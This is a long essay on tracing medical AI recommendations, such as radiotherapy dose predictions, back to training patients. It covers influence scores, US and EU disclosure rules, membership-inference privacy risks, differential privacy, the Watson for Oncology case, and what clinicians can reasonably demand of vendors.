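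An intensive-care specialist reviewed the six steps that had a relative influence above 5%. In one, which changed the estimate by 29%, a patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply but nobody had treated it. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and the pressure was stable before and after. The specialist concluded that the low reading was probably a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's previous normal reading and repeated the analysis, the step was no longer influential.

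In another step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but was not treated until the next recorded time. The specialist attributed the apparent delay to a wrong time stamp. When the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, that step also stopped being influential.

As with RapidPlan's flagged plans, a highly influential record wasn't necessarily wrong. In simulated cancer data, Gottesman and colleagues found influential steps in two cases. In one, patients had responded typically to chemotherapy, and the estimate was off by 8%. In the other, the estimate depended on extreme outliers and was off by 23%. A clinician could tell the two cases apart by looking at the steps, but not from the influence scores alone.

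The specialist had an easier task than the oncologists in Madrid. The specialist judged whether a particular record was plausible, could see what had happened before and after it, and didn't have to work out how thousands of other steps had contributed. The researchers could also test each correction by repeating the calculation. The study had only one specialist and one dataset, so it doesn't show how often such reviews would find real errors.

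## What must be disclosed about training cases, and what must stay private?

None of the main US or EU rules requires a developer to disclose which past patients influenced a particular recommendation. Some require a description of the whole training set, and the most detailed such requirement in the US ends in December 2026. Privacy also limits what a developer can reveal about any one patient, and the patients whose influence is most worth knowing tend to be the easiest to identify.

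### The US test for exempt software

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends a clinician to be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations that such software presents", so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them. The law firm Covington quotes this wording in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A developer can still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device.

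Most radiotherapy planning software can't qualify for the exemption, because exempt software can't process or analyse a medical image (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A network that predicts dose from a CT scan is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. The review test matters more for a recommendation such as hormone therapy, which a model could base on the patient's age, blood results and tumour stage.

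The condition doesn't mention training cases. FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. The 2022 version recommended describing the development data well enough for a clinician to judge whether it represented her patients, which is information about the dataset as a whole. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Another National Law Review summary says such software should still give the clinician relevant information about her patient, including what is unknown.

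*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA took no public comments on the revision and that its text doesn't specifically mention AI. The revision is therefore a poor guide to whether the "basis" of a machine-learning model's recommendation includes the patients it was trained on.

### The end of the federal model card

A separate federal rule did cover training data. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label.

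HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists "training and test data descriptions" among the required items. These describe the data as a whole, so a developer could comply in full without being able to link any recommendation to a past patient.

The health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has now withdrawn the requirement for model cards. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes the model cards and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

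ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. That is a good objection, because those staff may have found the cards useful even if clinicians rarely opened them during care.

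Relying on FDA also leaves a gap, since many tools inside the health record fall outside its device review. A model that recommends hormone therapy could be exempt from that review and, from late December, have no model card either. The hospital would then have to use its contract to request a description of the training patients. Radiotherapy planning systems are usually separate from the health record, so the cards probably covered few dose-prediction models anyway.

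### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act counts an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is normally the case for radiotherapy planning software. Its main provisions on data and explanation are these:

| Provision | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Developers use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine its origin, preparation, gaps and possible biases | The training set |
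| Article 11 and Annex IV | Developers document where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it | The training set |
| Article 12 | The system automatically logs events while it runs | The system's operation |
| Article 13 | Instructions for users include, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data | The training set |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can ask what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were | The decision |

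Annex IV comes closest to covering individual cases because it gives outlier detection as an example of data cleaning. The developers of a regression model would have to describe how they handled outliers, such as the rectum with a Cook's distance of 500 in the prostate model distributed with RapidPlan, but they wouldn't have to work out which recommendations that rectum would have changed. Article 11 gives a hospital no right to see the documentation because it is for regulators and the body that assesses the device.

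Article 86 doesn't cover treatment-planning models. It applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the other duties to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

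### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which arose after a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

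The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be.

That kind of explanation concerns the affected person's own features. For our prostate patient, it might describe how his predicted rectal dose would change if less of his rectum lay close to the target. It wouldn't identify the patients whose treatments the model had learned from.

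If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the judgment also requires it to give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. So even if a court read the "logic involved" to include training cases, a new patient would not necessarily get to see earlier patients' records.

Most treatment plans probably fall outside this right because an oncologist reviews and approves them. That could change if approval became a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

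### Testing whether a patient was in the training set

A model can reveal information about the patients it was trained on even if the developers never publish a list of them. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tests whether the developers trained the model on it. The attacker also needs access to the model and the means to train similar ones, according to Hellmich (2026, Technical University of Munich).

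The test works because a model's predictions are usually more confident for cases it was trained on. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes how Moritz Knolle, a doctoral student in Munich, compared the probability the target model predicted for a record with the probability predicted by his own model, which was not trained on that record. A large enough difference suggests that the record was in the target model's training set.

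In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle and colleagues attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including one with 21,799 electrocardiograms and another with 377,110 chest radiographs. Earlier studies had measured the average risk across all patients and found attacks no better than chance. Knolle's team measured the risk to each patient and found that their attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but identified some patients with nearly 100% certainty.

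An average success rate can hide those patients. If an attacker is right half the time for 990 patients and every time for the other 10, the average is 50.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Patients from under-represented groups were more common among the 1% at highest risk. Ntumba, of Imperial College London, which took part in the study, says these groups could be defined by disease, demographics or how the data were collected. More patients were also at high risk when the models were larger and more complex.

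Revealing that someone was in a training set matters most when everyone in the set has the same disease. Hellmich gives the example of a model that predicts from blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. A blood test alone may not reveal that somebody has cancer, but its presence in that model's training set is strong evidence that they do. An insurer who learned this could charge the person more.

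The added harm may be smaller for dose prediction. To compare a predicted dose with the dose a man received, the attacker needs his treatment plan, and anyone who has the plan already knows he had radiotherapy. The attack could still reveal which hospital treated him or that the hospital had shared his record. The seven datasets don't establish how well the attack would work on a dose-prediction network.

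### Why unusual patients are easiest to find

The five bladder patients show how influence and privacy conflict. In a linear regression, the error on a past patient's own dose depends on whether he was in the training set:

error without him = error with him ÷ (1 − leverage)

For the patients with 40 and 100 cm³ of bladder near the target, this gives

| Patient (cm³) | Dose received (Gy) | Prediction with him in training (Gy) | Prediction without him (Gy) |
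|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 31.60 | 30.75 |
| 100 | 50 | 51.04 | 63.00 |

An attacker wouldn't have the same four other patients, but could train several models on similar men. If those models predict about 63 Gy for the 100 cm³ patient while the clinic's model predicts 51 Gy, the clinic probably trained its model on him. Including the 40 cm³ patient in the training data changes his own prediction by only 0.85 Gy, which ordinary differences between models could easily hide.

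A second man with the same anatomy and plan would give the 100 cm³ patient some protection. With both in the training set, the model predicts 50.54 Gy for them. Removing one raises the prediction only to 51.04 Gy, so the attacker would struggle to tell whether the set contained one or both. Patients from well-represented groups have many such close matches, but those from small groups may have none.

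The 100 cm³ patient's high leverage makes him easy to find, and it is also why an oncologist might want to know about him. He barely affects the predictions for some new patients. But when a recommendation depends heavily on one past patient, the new patient often has unusual anatomy, and the past patient is then likely to be unusual too.

Showing clinicians a list of influential patients would reveal that those patients were in the training set, without anyone having to attack the model. Removing the names helps, but an acquaintance could still recognise a patient from a scan showing an artificial hip, together with the treatment year and hospital.

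### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's record can affect what anyone learns from a model. The developers add randomness to training so that, for any possible result,

probability with his record ≤ e^ε × probability with another patient's record in its place

The developers choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the set contains this man's record or the other one. With ε = 1, no attack on the model can make the attacker more than 73% sure. With ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is almost no protection. (Methods for neural networks usually allow a small probability that the limit fails.)

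A simple average shows what this does to tracing. Suppose a clinic wants to publish the mean bladder dose of 400 past patients, each of whom received between 0 and 60 Gy. Replacing one man's record can change the mean by at most

60 ÷ 400 = 0.15 Gy

The standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.15 ÷ ε

With ε = 1, the noise is 0.21 Gy. The published mean is still useful for planning, but the noise is larger than the greatest effect any one man could have on it. Collecting more patients wouldn't change this, because both shrink together. With ε = 10, the noise falls to 0.02 Gy, and a man with an extreme dose could stand out again.

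To protect patients' privacy when training a neural network, developers usually cap the length of each patient's gradient and add noise to the total at every update. Influence functions and TracIn both depend on those gradients. The cap reduces the effect of patients who would otherwise stand out, and the noise makes networks trained on the same cases differ more from one another. If a patient's effect halves and the spread between training runs doubles, developers need 16 times as many runs to measure the effect with the same reliability.

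Differential privacy therefore weakens the link between a recommendation and any single patient, as well as hiding it. When the protection is strong, no one patient affects the model enough to explain much of a recommendation. A developer could tell the oncologist this, and it might reassure her that her patient's dose didn't depend on one odd case.

Groups of patients can still have a visible effect. In the same example, 20 men from one hospital could together change the mean by up to 3 Gy, about 14 times the noise. Developers could therefore detect that a hospital had outlined bladders wrongly for a year, even if they couldn't measure any one patient's contribution.

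Physics World reports that differential privacy can protect patients while maintaining a model's diagnostic accuracy, though few hospitals or clinics have adopted it. Accuracy may well hold up on average, but the cap on each patient's influence limits how much a model can learn from the only training patient with a rare anatomy, so the next patient like him could get a worse prediction.

### Who has the cases?

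A hospital that bought its model usually needs the vendor to trace a recommendation, because the vendor holds the training cases. If several hospitals pooled their plans to train the model, each can examine its own patients but can't compare them with the other hospitals' patients.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied how outsiders can attribute a model's outputs to its training data when the developer won't release the model. They trained a substitute network on the same data and calculated its influence scores. These were close to the original model's scores if both networks had the same general architecture, even when they differed in size. The method failed when the architectures differed, even when the researchers could query the original and train the substitute to imitate it.

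Untrained networks also produced informative scores. This helps outsiders with little computing power, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect how similar two cases look to that type of network, rather than what the network learned from them.

All of these methods assume access to the full training set. Zhang and colleagues say the task can't be done without it, because there are no individual cases to score. They justify the assumption partly by pointing to laws on training data, including the AI Act's requirement for public summaries. That requirement applies to general-purpose models, and a summary wouldn't contain the individual cases. A hospital that buys a dose-prediction network can use it as often as it likes but doesn't have the training patients' data, which is the opposite of the situation they mainly studied.

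A hospital may delete old training records when it no longer has grounds to keep them, or a patient may succeed in having his record erased. Deleting a record doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it. But developers can no longer retrain the model with and without that record, so they can't check an old influence score even if somebody saved it.

### Keeping a record during training

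Developers can preserve part of the trace by recording it while they train the model. Common tools such as MLflow and DVC track data files and model versions. A planning team could use such a record to find out whether a model was trained on a patient's original plan or the re-planned version. But Nautival (2026) notes in *Traceprop* that these tools give no influence scores.

Traceprop adds the missing scores. Training produces a gradient for each case and normally discards it, but Traceprop saves a compressed copy linked to the case's source file. When someone asks about a new output, it compares that output's gradient with the saved ones, without processing the whole training set again.

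Traceprop adds a modest amount of work to training. When Nautival adapted a language model with about 1 billion parameters, Traceprop increased training time by 2.6%, compared with 10.7% for the best single-pass version of a rival tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the increases were 11.3% and 27.0%. In the simplest configuration, each saved gradient took up about 2 kilobytes, so a record of 400 cases would need less than a megabyte.

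Recording the gradients doesn't make the scores more trustworthy. On a small language model, scores from Traceprop and the rival tool both had an average rank correlation of about 0.64 with the results of actual retraining. On a larger model, the retraining results were too noisy for Nautival to distinguish the methods. Simpler checks, such as the size of a case's gradient, found mislabelled cases just as well. None of the tests involved a dose-prediction network.

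Nautival presents the saved lineage as a way to answer audit questions under Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs of the systems' operation. A hospital could comply with Article 26 by recording when a planning model ran, on which patient and with what result, without being able to trace any dose to a training case.

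A saved gradient also creates a privacy problem. The developer can use it to calculate a past patient's influence after his scan is deleted, but its link to his file confirms that he was in the training set. Deleting the scan while keeping the linked gradient may therefore not be enough to erase his data. Deleting the link as well would protect him better, but the developer could then no longer tell which patient the influence score referred to.

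## What can clinicians reasonably demand?

Clinicians can reasonably demand to know what kinds of patients a model learned from, how well it works in their hospital, and whether a new patient is unlike the training cases. They can also insist on an investigation if a patient comes to harm. A list of influential patients for every recommendation isn't worth demanding at present, because it would seldom change what clinicians do. How much more explanation they need depends mainly on what they can check before treatment starts.

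### Does she have to explain a recommendation to use it?

Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that a model's good test results aren't always enough to justify using it. The argument starts from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, a model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation should work better for her than the alternatives. Without that reason, she may be unable to give informed consent.

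Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a model because it has tested well, and asks for more than good test results only when the principles of shared decision-making apply. The woman also needs a medical reason. If she learned that the 40 most influential training patients had mostly had both breasts removed, she would know what earlier doctors had chosen, but not whether they were right.

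Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring explanations. They prefer "thorough and rigorous validation" (quoted in Holm) across many different populations. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019. As Grote (2023) summarises it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, medicine often has treatments that work before anyone understands why, so a model should have to meet the same standards of evidence as a drug, preferably in randomised trials.

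A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that this was false. Some clinicians seem to share London's priorities. The 14 intensive-care staff in Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, valued explanations but weren't greatly troubled when two methods explained the same alert differently, as long as the alert was accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the middle position that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a model and justify their decisions.

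Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, worry about hidden value judgements. A model's recommendation of a course of chemotherapy may rest on a judgement about how much suffering a longer life is worth, and a patient can't object to a judgement that nobody can see. A model trained on past prescriptions for hormone therapy would reflect how earlier doctors and patients weighed survival against side effects.

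In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) think the trouble in such cases is the lack of choice, not the model's opacity. They suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments and that the patient should also hear about the risks of each. Our prostate patient could then compare 6 months of hormone therapy with 18. This seems a better remedy than tracing, although the ranking could still reflect somebody else's values.

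Durán and Jongsma base trust on reliability, so a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, its record in use, and expert judgement. But they add that the doctor still has to decide what to do about the result. When an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, two doctors who both put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

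Grote's main objection is that this account doesn't specify how reliable a model has to be. Under its formal definition, a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could qualify. Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, meaning that someone with the right background can follow how the inputs lead to the output. Regressions are the simplest kind. Others are neural networks with added parts that people can inspect, such as the prototypes in ProtoPNet.

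Making a model interpretable may reduce its accuracy somewhat. Grote's main example is a mammography network that compares lesions with prototypes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.84. It isn't clear how a network that didn't have to use prototypes would have scored. Treatment planning already uses regressions routinely, so a clinic can compare one with a network on its own patients. If the two do equally well, the regression is the better choice because it is much easier to trace.

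### Comparing models with colleagues and medicines

An experienced planner who says 24 Gy to the rectum is achievable can't list the past patients behind that judgement. But a colleague can ask her why, and what would change her mind. Her answer may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, and Durán and Jongsma point out that people generally accept such explanations from one another. It can still be useful, because if she says a loop of bowel lies against the target, the colleague can check the scan.

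A physicist can ask "what if" questions of a model by changing a contour or the prescribed dose and running it again. She can also test it on hundreds of old cases, more than any human planner would have time to work through. But the model won't flag an odd-looking scan or a patient who has trouble lying still. So the comparison with human experts supports demanding a way to ask these questions and a person who takes responsibility for the plan, but not a list of the training patients behind a recommendation, since human experts can't provide such a list either.

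Grote reports one argument for holding software to stricter standards, which is that its faults result from people's design choices, and somebody has to be able to examine those choices. They include the choice of training cases. This is a good reason to let an auditor see the cases, but it doesn't require every clinician to see them with every plan.

Medicines are the other common comparison, because doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone knew how it worked. Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Most planning models stay fixed after training, but the clinics that use them change when they buy a new scanner or adopt smaller safety margins.

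Grote adds that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor. A single successful trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug.

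The comparison with medicines also suggests that clinicians who use a planning model need a description of its training set, while the influence of individual patients mostly concerns the people who build and audit the model. Before prescribing a drug, a doctor may ask how old the trial's participants were, how ill they were and who was excluded. She doesn't ask which participants raised the average benefit, although a statistician could calculate this by leaving out each one in turn.

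### What she can check before treatment

A physicist can check a radiation plan without knowing anything about the model that helped produce it. She can recalculate the dose from the machine settings with a second program, or deliver the plan to a measuring device instead of a patient. She can then compare the dose with the clinic's limits. A plan that gives 40 Gy to 46% of the prostate patient's rectum is within the 50% limit described earlier but above the ideal of 38%, regardless of which patients the model was trained on.

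The oncologist can also find out whether a better plan is possible. If the planner tightens the rectal objective, reruns the optimiser and the figure falls from 46% to 37% with the same target coverage, the first plan was poor. If the target loses dose, 46% may be close to the best this man's anatomy allows. This tests the recommendation for this patient before he receives any radiation, so it answers her question more directly than any information about earlier patients could.

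But these checks depend on correct inputs. If the rectal contour stops 2 cm short, both dose calculations can agree and the DVH can look excellent while the uncontoured part of the rectum gets a high dose. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* warns that DVH figures can miss clinically important faults, so a person still has to look at the contours and the dose map.

A recommendation for six months of hormone therapy can't be rehearsed in this way. The oncologist can check the guideline and whether the model used the right tumour stage and blood results. But she can't calculate whether this man's cancer will return, and may not find out for years. If the model departs from the guideline, she needs a medical reason to follow the model, so Holm's argument is strongest here. She also has more need to know where the recommendation came from, because she can check so little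 else.

Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against unexplained algorithms that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole. A planning model whose output a physicist checks clearly doesn't act autonomously. If an oncologist routinely approved drug recommendations that she couldn't check, her system would be close to autonomous.

### Watson for Oncology

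Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals, shows what users can miss when they don't know where the training cases came from. It sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with supporting literature. According to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, its advice came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who trained it by entering how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. A user could easily have assumed that the advice came instead from the medical text the system had taken in, which was nearly 15 million pages by the end of 2015.

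Many of the patients used to train IBM's cancer treatment model were invented. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to STAT's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the slides attributed the problem mostly to training on a small number of invented cases and the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. IBM told Fortune (2018) that this was not an accurate or timely picture, and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products. The New York hospital, quoted by Advisory Board (2018), replied that the unsafe advice arose during testing and never went to real patients.

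The hospital also defended using invented cases, arguing that old records may not reflect the newest standards of care. This is a fair point, and planning teams re-plan old training cases for a similar reason. But users needed to know about the invented cases, and Daily Dot reports that IBM's website described the training data as coming from real patients.

If an oncologist in Amsterdam had been able to trace one of Watson's recommendations to its most influential training case, she might have found an invented patient and a New York specialist's opinion, with no evidence that the treatment had ever helped anyone. She could have learned the same about every recommendation from a short, accurate description of the training set, without influence scores.

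She couldn't have learned from it which recommendations to distrust, because that takes testing. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) tested Watson on 190 invented patients who had had surgery for colon cancer, with characteristics chosen to cover the branches of the Dutch guideline. For 36% of them, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline didn't support. For another 51%, it listed such treatment for consideration. When they repeated the comparison with the main US guideline, they found no cases of either kind.

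So Watson's advice for Dutch patients was largely American. This doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since the guidelines differ, but a Dutch hospital would have wanted to know before using it. The researchers found this out without seeing any training cases. After some practice, they could enter a patient's data in about a minute and a half.

The age of Watson's training also mattered. Mark Kris, who led the training in New York, said in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation. He called updating Watson "a struggle". A useful description of a training set therefore includes the date the developers last revised it.

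Good results elsewhere would have been a poor substitute for a local test. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of Watson, whose agreement with clinical teams ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended treatments. These figures don't measure how often Watson was right, because the clinical teams could also be wrong.

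### Demands worth making

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends that anyone evaluating an explanation specify who will use it, for what task and for which decision. Clinicians can specify the same things when they make demands of vendors.

Clinicians can reasonably demand a description of the training set, because the developer already has the information and the hospital can use it to decide whether to buy the model and which patients to exclude. The description has to be specific to be useful. A list of the contoured organs could have alerted Piliero's department that the model might not spare the pudendal arteries, whereas "data from several institutions" would not have. The hospital should also ask for the prescriptions and beam arrangements, the number of patients with each kind of unusual anatomy, and whether the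 doses came from original or re-planned treatments. For a model that recommends drugs, it should ask whether the model learned what doctors prescribed or how patients fared. US and EU rules don't guarantee all of this information, so hospitals should require it in the contract.

Local validation is also feasible, because a hospital can run the finished model on its own past patients. The planners should make complete plans, since errors in the prediction can shrink or grow in the optimiser, and physicians should judge them without knowing which plans came from the model. The size of the test limits what it can show. If the model has no serious failures in *n* patients, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

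1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model has no failures in 30 test patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 10%. With 100 patients, the limit is about 3%. A hospital that finds no failures in 30 ordinary patients can reasonably start using the model, as long as clinicians keep reviewing its recommendations carefully. The hospital should also test difficult patients separately, and repeat the test when its scanners, margins or software change.

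Clinicians can't easily tell when to overrule a model they don't understand, as Grote points out, and a warning about unusual patients would help. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a review by specialists at the University of Rochester and elsewhere, recommends explicit limits on where a model may operate. It suggests requiring a physician to review cases with high-risk anatomy, a large overlap between the target and an organ, or contours in which the software has low confidence. This advice isn't binding, but a clinic could adopt it at once for anything it can measure on the scan.

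For a regression, the warning can be a simple calculation, because the leverage formula also works for new patients, though their leverage can exceed 1. The clinic could require manual planning for any patient whose leverage is higher than that of every training case, much as the Duke researchers did for lymph-node patients. In the five-patient bladder example, the highest leverage in the training set is 0.92. A man with 160 cm³ near the target has a leverage of 3.08, which triggers the warning. The regression line predicts a mean bladder dose of 70.48 Gy for him, which is absurd because it exceeds the 60 Gy prescribed to his tumour.

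The rule can still fail to flag patients it should. A man with 95 cm³ has a leverage of 0.81 and triggers no warning, but only because the training set contains one patient with 100 cm³. That patient has a weight of 0.86 in the prediction. Without him, the new man's leverage would be 10.05, against a maximum of 0.70 for the remaining four training patients. One unusual training case therefore prevents the warning for similar patients, although a single case is very little to learn from.

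Any hospital with a searchable archive can show similar cases on request, and these can change a decision when the oncologist suspects that a plan could be better. She should be able to choose the features used for matching. Showing cases automatically with every plan is less attractive because many of the Madrid oncologists misunderstood them.

If a patient is seriously harmed, clinicians should be able to demand an investigation. To make one possible, the hospital should save the model version, its inputs and predictions, the objectives, the planner's edits and the delivered plan. Investigators should begin with the patient's contours and doses, because a wrong contour or a manual change can explain a bad plan without any fault in the training data. If they suspect that a group of training cases contributed, the vendor should retrain the model with the whole group corrected or removed,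 then rerun it on the patient's data.

Suppose a man received 40 Gy or more to 58% of his rectum, and retraining without the faulty cases lowers the predicted share from 47% to 46%. The faulty cases then account for little of the dose he received. Even a large change would show only that the cases affected the plan, not that the extra dose caused his injury. The result would come too late to help him, but the hospital could use it to decide whether to withdraw the model and which other patients to check.

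### A list of influential patients for every recommendation

This demand is feasible for a regression if somebody keeps the training measurements. For a neural network, software can produce a list, but the scores aren't yet accurate enough for a single patient. The list also carries the privacy risks described earlier.

Even a perfect list of the training patients who influenced a recommendation would seldom help an oncologist decide whether to follow it. If the list showed that a 2019 patient's plan had raised the predicted rectal dose, she could accept the new plan, ask for a lower dose or reject the model's advice. The choice depends on whether the new plan meets the dose limits and whether a better one is possible, and she can check both directly. If she thinks the 2019 plan was faulty, she should report it to the developer.

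The man with 95 cm³ of bladder near the target is an exception, because nearly all of his prediction comes from one past patient. Knowing this, the clinic should plan his treatment by hand or look for more cases like his. But the oncologist doesn't need the past patient's identity. The software could report that the largest single weight is 0.86, or that the effective sample size is only about 2.1. For regressions and other models with exact weights, clinicians can reasonably demand such a figure with every recommendation. Either figure takes little computation and reveals much less about the past patient than his scan would.

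### A man with an artificial hip

Suppose our prostate patient has a metal replacement for his right hip. Metal causes bright and dark streaks on a CT scan, which can hide the edges of organs and give the planning software the wrong tissue densities. The implant also weakens and scatters the beam, so planners usually try not to aim through it. This leaves fewer beam directions to choose from, and the rectum or bladder may have to receive more dose as a result.

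A regression based on bladder volume would not flag a man with a metal hip implant, because the model has no hip measurement. If he has an ordinary bladder, with 45 cm³ of it near the target, his leverage is about 0.21, which is lower than that of most training cases. An image-based distance, such as the one in the Toronto atlas system, might respond to the metal, but it could also respond to a harmless change of scanner. The clinic can avoid this uncertainty with a written rule that every patient with a hip implant gets a manual review.

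Planners can use the description of the training set to judge how much to expect from the model. The UCSD prostate set apparently includes one man with an artificial hip, which isn't enough for a model to learn how the implant should change the rectal dose. RapidPlan does at least account for the new patient's beam arrangement. A network that receives only the scan and contours might predict a dose that assumes beams from every direction.

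A model might predict that 33% of the rectum will receive 40 Gy, when a plan that avoids the patient's hip implant gives 45%. If the planner insists on 33%, the optimiser may reduce the dose at the edge of the target. If the planner lets the beams pass through the metal, the plan may look excellent on screen and still be wrong. The usual checks could miss the error, because a second program may read the same false densities from the scan and the measuring device has no metal hip in it. The physicist therefore has to correct the streaked areas of the scan and enter the implant's material before anyone can trust either calculation.

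Next, the planner searches the archive for men with hip implants who were treated earlier. He finds three, whose plans gave 40 Gy to 42%, 44% and 49% of the rectum, which suggests that 45% is realistic. When he tightens the rectal objective once more, the target begins to lose dose. The oncologist therefore has good reason to accept 45%, which is above the ideal of 38% but within the 50% limit.

The three men are too few to validate the model for patients with implants. Even if it had worked well for all three, a failure rate of up to 63% would still be plausible. The oncologist can approve this plan because the planner and physicist have checked it for this patient, but the model's next prediction for a man with an artificial hip will need the same checks.
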